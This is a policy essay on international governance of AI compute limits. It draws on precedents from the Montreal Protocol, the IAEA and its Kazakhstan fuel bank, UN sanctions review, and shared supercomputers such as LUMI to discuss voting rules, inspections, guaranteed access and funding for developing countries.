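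A single dangerous AI model could do harm worldwide wherever its developer trained it, so giving Indonesia ten more years of unrestricted training would be risky. It would be safer to give Indonesia extra time to register its data centres, pass the necessary laws and train inspectors. The United States and China could also accept inspections a few years before anyone else, which would show other governments that the limits were real.

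### Can every country vote without blocking every decision?

In September 2026 the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the UN Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to standards that these countries had too little part in writing. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN that year, up from five in 2022.

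The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all these countries a voice but cannot decide anything. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including everyone gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes agreement harder. Protecting children, which hardly any government opposes, was among the most common themes in its first round. A limit on compute would be much more divisive. If the Dialogue required consensus to set one, a single government could block it, as happens at the nuclear treaty's review conferences.

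The Montreal Protocol has a better voting rule. Its parties try for consensus, but if that fails they can tighten an existing limit by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) counts 147 developing countries under the Protocol, which leaves 51 other parties. If all 198 voted, two-thirds would be

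$$\frac{2}{3} \times 198 = 132$$

so the developing countries could outvote everyone else if that were the only condition. Because each group must also agree, 26 of the richer parties or 74 of the developing ones can block a change.

Once the parties adopt a tighter limit, it binds all of them without a new treaty. They have used this procedure several times, almost always after reaching consensus. A compute regime would need a similar procedure to keep its thresholds up to date.

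One difficulty with copying the rule for AI is that the group of countries with frontier developers might have only two members, the United States and China. Each would then have a veto, because a majority of two requires both. Other countries would at least have a joint veto, which they don't have over American licences today.

### Published criteria and somewhere to appeal

An exporter can already appeal a rejected licence application, but only to the head of the bureau that rejected it, and US law rules out most court review. The appeal can't challenge a regulation, so Brazil can't use it to contest its place on the list.

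The UN has a better procedure for people and companies on its sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. European judges had objected that those listed had no proper way to contest the decision, and in 2009 the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal. The ombudsperson gathers evidence, meets the petitioner and recommends whether to keep the name on the list. A recommendation to remove the name takes effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously disagrees or one of its members refers the case to the full Council. Most petitions have succeeded.

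A similar reviewer could examine American evidence about a Malaysian buyer without publishing it. A regime could also set a deadline for first decisions, such as the 30 days the US government already allows itself when companies in the United Arab Emirates apply for licence-free access. The reviewer would still depend on what Washington chose to reveal, as the UN ombudsperson depends on governments to share their intelligence. Washington would resist giving up the final decision on individual buyers, but it could keep that power in emergencies if it had to explain its reasons to the reviewer afterwards.

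### Whose inspectors?

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*. Weapons inspections in Iraq show why independence matters. In the 1990s, the UN's inspection mission there relied on staff and equipment that governments lent it. In 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used the mission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The UN replaced the mission with a body that employed its own inspectors.

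The IAEA also employs its own inspectors. In March 2003 it told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Niger were not authentic, and that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. It was right, but the United States, its largest funder, invaded Iraq anyway.

An independent inspectorate can establish facts that other governments believe, and it can clear a company as well as accuse one, but it cannot restrain a great power. With such an inspectorate, Malaysia's parliament would not have to take Washington's word that chips were missing. The inspectors would still need technical help from chip designers, most of them American, which would limit their independence.

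A universal use threshold would also require more inspection than a quota does. Customs officers can count chips at a port, but inspectors would have to check records or equipment inside the data centre to find out what 20,000 chips in Johor are computing. Customers would want assurance that inspectors could not copy their models or data, which is another reason the inspectors should not work for one supplier's government.

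### The fuel bank that nobody has used

The closest precedent for guaranteed civilian access is a store of nuclear fuel in Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for countries that lose their supply in exceptional circumstances and cannot buy fuel elsewhere. To qualify, a country must have IAEA inspections covering all its nuclear material, with no finding that any was diverted. The IAEA owns and controls the stock, so no supplier state can refuse a delivery.

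The bank is small. According to the IAEA, its 90 tonnes are typically enough to fill one 1,000-megawatt reactor or refuel it three times. Donors including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates contributed $150 million, which The Times of Central Asia reports should cover about 20 years of operation.

The host plant said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that no country had asked for any of the fuel since the bank opened in December 2019. The bank could still be useful as insurance even if no country draws on it. But its record gives little evidence that the guarantee changed anyone's behaviour, and no country has publicly given up plans to enrich uranium because of it.

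When the IAEA's board approved the nuclear fuel bank in December 2010, no country voted against it, but Argentina, Brazil and South Africa abstained. Some developing countries feared that suppliers would treat guaranteed fuel as a reason to deny them enrichment technology. Brazil could have the same worry about compute, since suppliers could use guaranteed access to someone else's data centre as a reason not to let it build its own.

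A compute bank would also cost more to maintain. At $50,000 per installed chip, $150 million would buy 3,000 chips. If the bank replaced them every five years, it would need four sets over 20 years:

$$4 \times 3{,}000 \times \$50{,}000 = \$600 \text{ million}$$

before electricity and staff. Leaving them idle would be wasteful. Researchers could use them in normal times and give way when a country lost its usual supply.

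After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, few governments would rely on an American promise alone. They would have more confidence in chips if an international body already owned them and kept them outside the United States. But US export law would still apply to the chips abroad, and Nvidia could withhold software updates or spare parts. Before the first emergency, the United States would therefore have to give up the right to interfere.

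The host of a compute bank would matter too, and a country that both sides can accept as a custodian would be a good choice. Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026), for example, reports that Kazakhstan was willing to take Iran's highly enriched uranium if Tehran and Washington reached an agreement.

### What did paying countries to comply achieve?

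China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until richer countries offered to help pay for compliance. In 1990 the donors agreed on $160 million for three years, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Protocol also restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which gave both countries a second reason to join.

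The resulting Multilateral Fund has mostly worked. By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had disbursed $3.90 billion, or 76 per cent, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It has approved more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries, including training for technicians and customs officers. Developing countries have completely phased out CFCs.

Donors share control of the fund with developing countries. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) from IGSD, a Washington environmental institute, describes a committee of seven developing and seven developed members. Before each three-year budget, an expert task force estimates what compliance will cost, most recently in UNEP's *Report of the TEAP Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force* (2026). Countries can then argue about that estimate instead of just asking for more.

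The Multilateral Fund's latest budget was its largest yet, at about $1 billion, according to Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund*. IGSD puts the previous three-year budget at $540 million. But the fund's committee approved only $138 million of projects in 2025, according to the fund's *2025* (2025), and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, criticised it for leaving so much unspent.

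The Multilateral Fund mainly helped countries that used more of the chemicals, not the poorest countries. The fund divides most of its approvals between low-use and higher-use countries, and the higher-use countries got 91 per cent of those. This made sense, because the purpose was to reduce use. A compute fund on the same principle would pay Malaysia and Brazil to comply with limits, but offer little to Malawi, which has almost no compute to limit.

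Compute also has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's substitutes. A refrigerator factory could use its grant to switch to another gas and keep selling refrigerators. A Malaysian company that could not train a large model would have no other way to make the same product, though access to someone else's model might partly replace it. Compensation might therefore have to cover lost opportunities, which are much harder to price than new factory equipment.

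The nuclear bargain also includes aid. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme helps about 150 countries and territories, and its main fund has a target of roughly €90 million a year. Much of the work is in cancer treatment, farming and radiation safety. Members usually pay more than 90% of the target, but their contributions are voluntary. Most of the money for inspections, by contrast, comes from the agency's regular budget. Developing countries have long asked for aid to be as predictable as inspection funding.

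Aid can also spread dangerous capabilities. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found that countries receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Some governments may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, so the aid may not have caused their programmes. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful about what help a compute regime offers. Training doctors to use AI is unlikely to lead to a dangerous model, but granting a country several thousand chips without supervising their use might.

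### What has anyone paid for AI?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) considers sharing computing power and data, access to finished AI systems, or the money that AI earns. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) had earlier proposed a way to share the money, in which companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. No leading AI company has announced signing such a clause.

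The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would bring countries with almost no AI capacity up to a basic level of computing, data and skills within two to four years. Donors, UN bodies and recipients would sit on its steering committee, and independent experts would assess the projects.

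In February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the Global AI Fund, which he said was under 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he was still preparing recommendations for the fund, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a separate UN-backed training network.

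| Scheme | Sum pledged or sought | Publicly reported payments |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, to 2025 | $5.14 billion pledged | $3.90 billion |
| UN Global Fund for AI | $3 billion sought | None by early December 2026 |
| African AI fund | $60 billion sought | None by early December 2026 |

The United Nations warned in 2025 that several AI funding announcements had no clear source of money. One of its own ideas is for technology companies to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take

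$$\frac{\$3 \text{ billion}}{0.0005} = \$6 \text{ trillion}$$

of transactions. The UN compares this to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments made passengers pay that charge, and a company could stop donating whenever it liked.

If the fund raised $3 billion and divided it equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million. That would buy about 650 installed chips, with nothing left for skills, data or electricity. A payment of that size would not compensate Malaysia for lost data centre business.

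### Sharing chips without handing them over

Several European countries already share LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland with nearly 12,000 AI chips from AMD. It cost about €200 million, of which an EU body paid roughly half and a group of countries paid the rest. Researchers from across Europe can apply for half of the computing time, and the contributing countries divide the other half according to what they paid. Scientists in Poland and Switzerland, which both contributed, would have kept access to these chips under the 2025 quotas, whatever their own countries could import.

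A shared pool of chips is easier to supervise than the same chips spread across twenty countries. Its staff know who each user is and can stop a run that goes over a threshold. But they may not know what a user will do with a finished model, and a researcher can take a copy home. The safest arrangement would let users run the most capable models on the shared machine but not download them, although that would give users less independence.

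Political disputes can end access to shared facilities too. CERN, Europe's physics laboratory, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 over the war in Ukraine. An African or Latin American government joining a compute pool would want the agreement to specify who could exclude it, on what grounds and with how much notice.

A shared supercomputer need not be prohibitively expensive. If Africa's 54 countries split the cost of a machine like LUMI equally, each would pay a little over $4 million, though richer members would probably have to pay more so that poorer ones could join. They would still have to buy new chips every few years. If the United States later added the host country to its licence list, the whole pool would depend on an American official to approve those purchases, unless the United States had guaranteed replacements when the members set it up.
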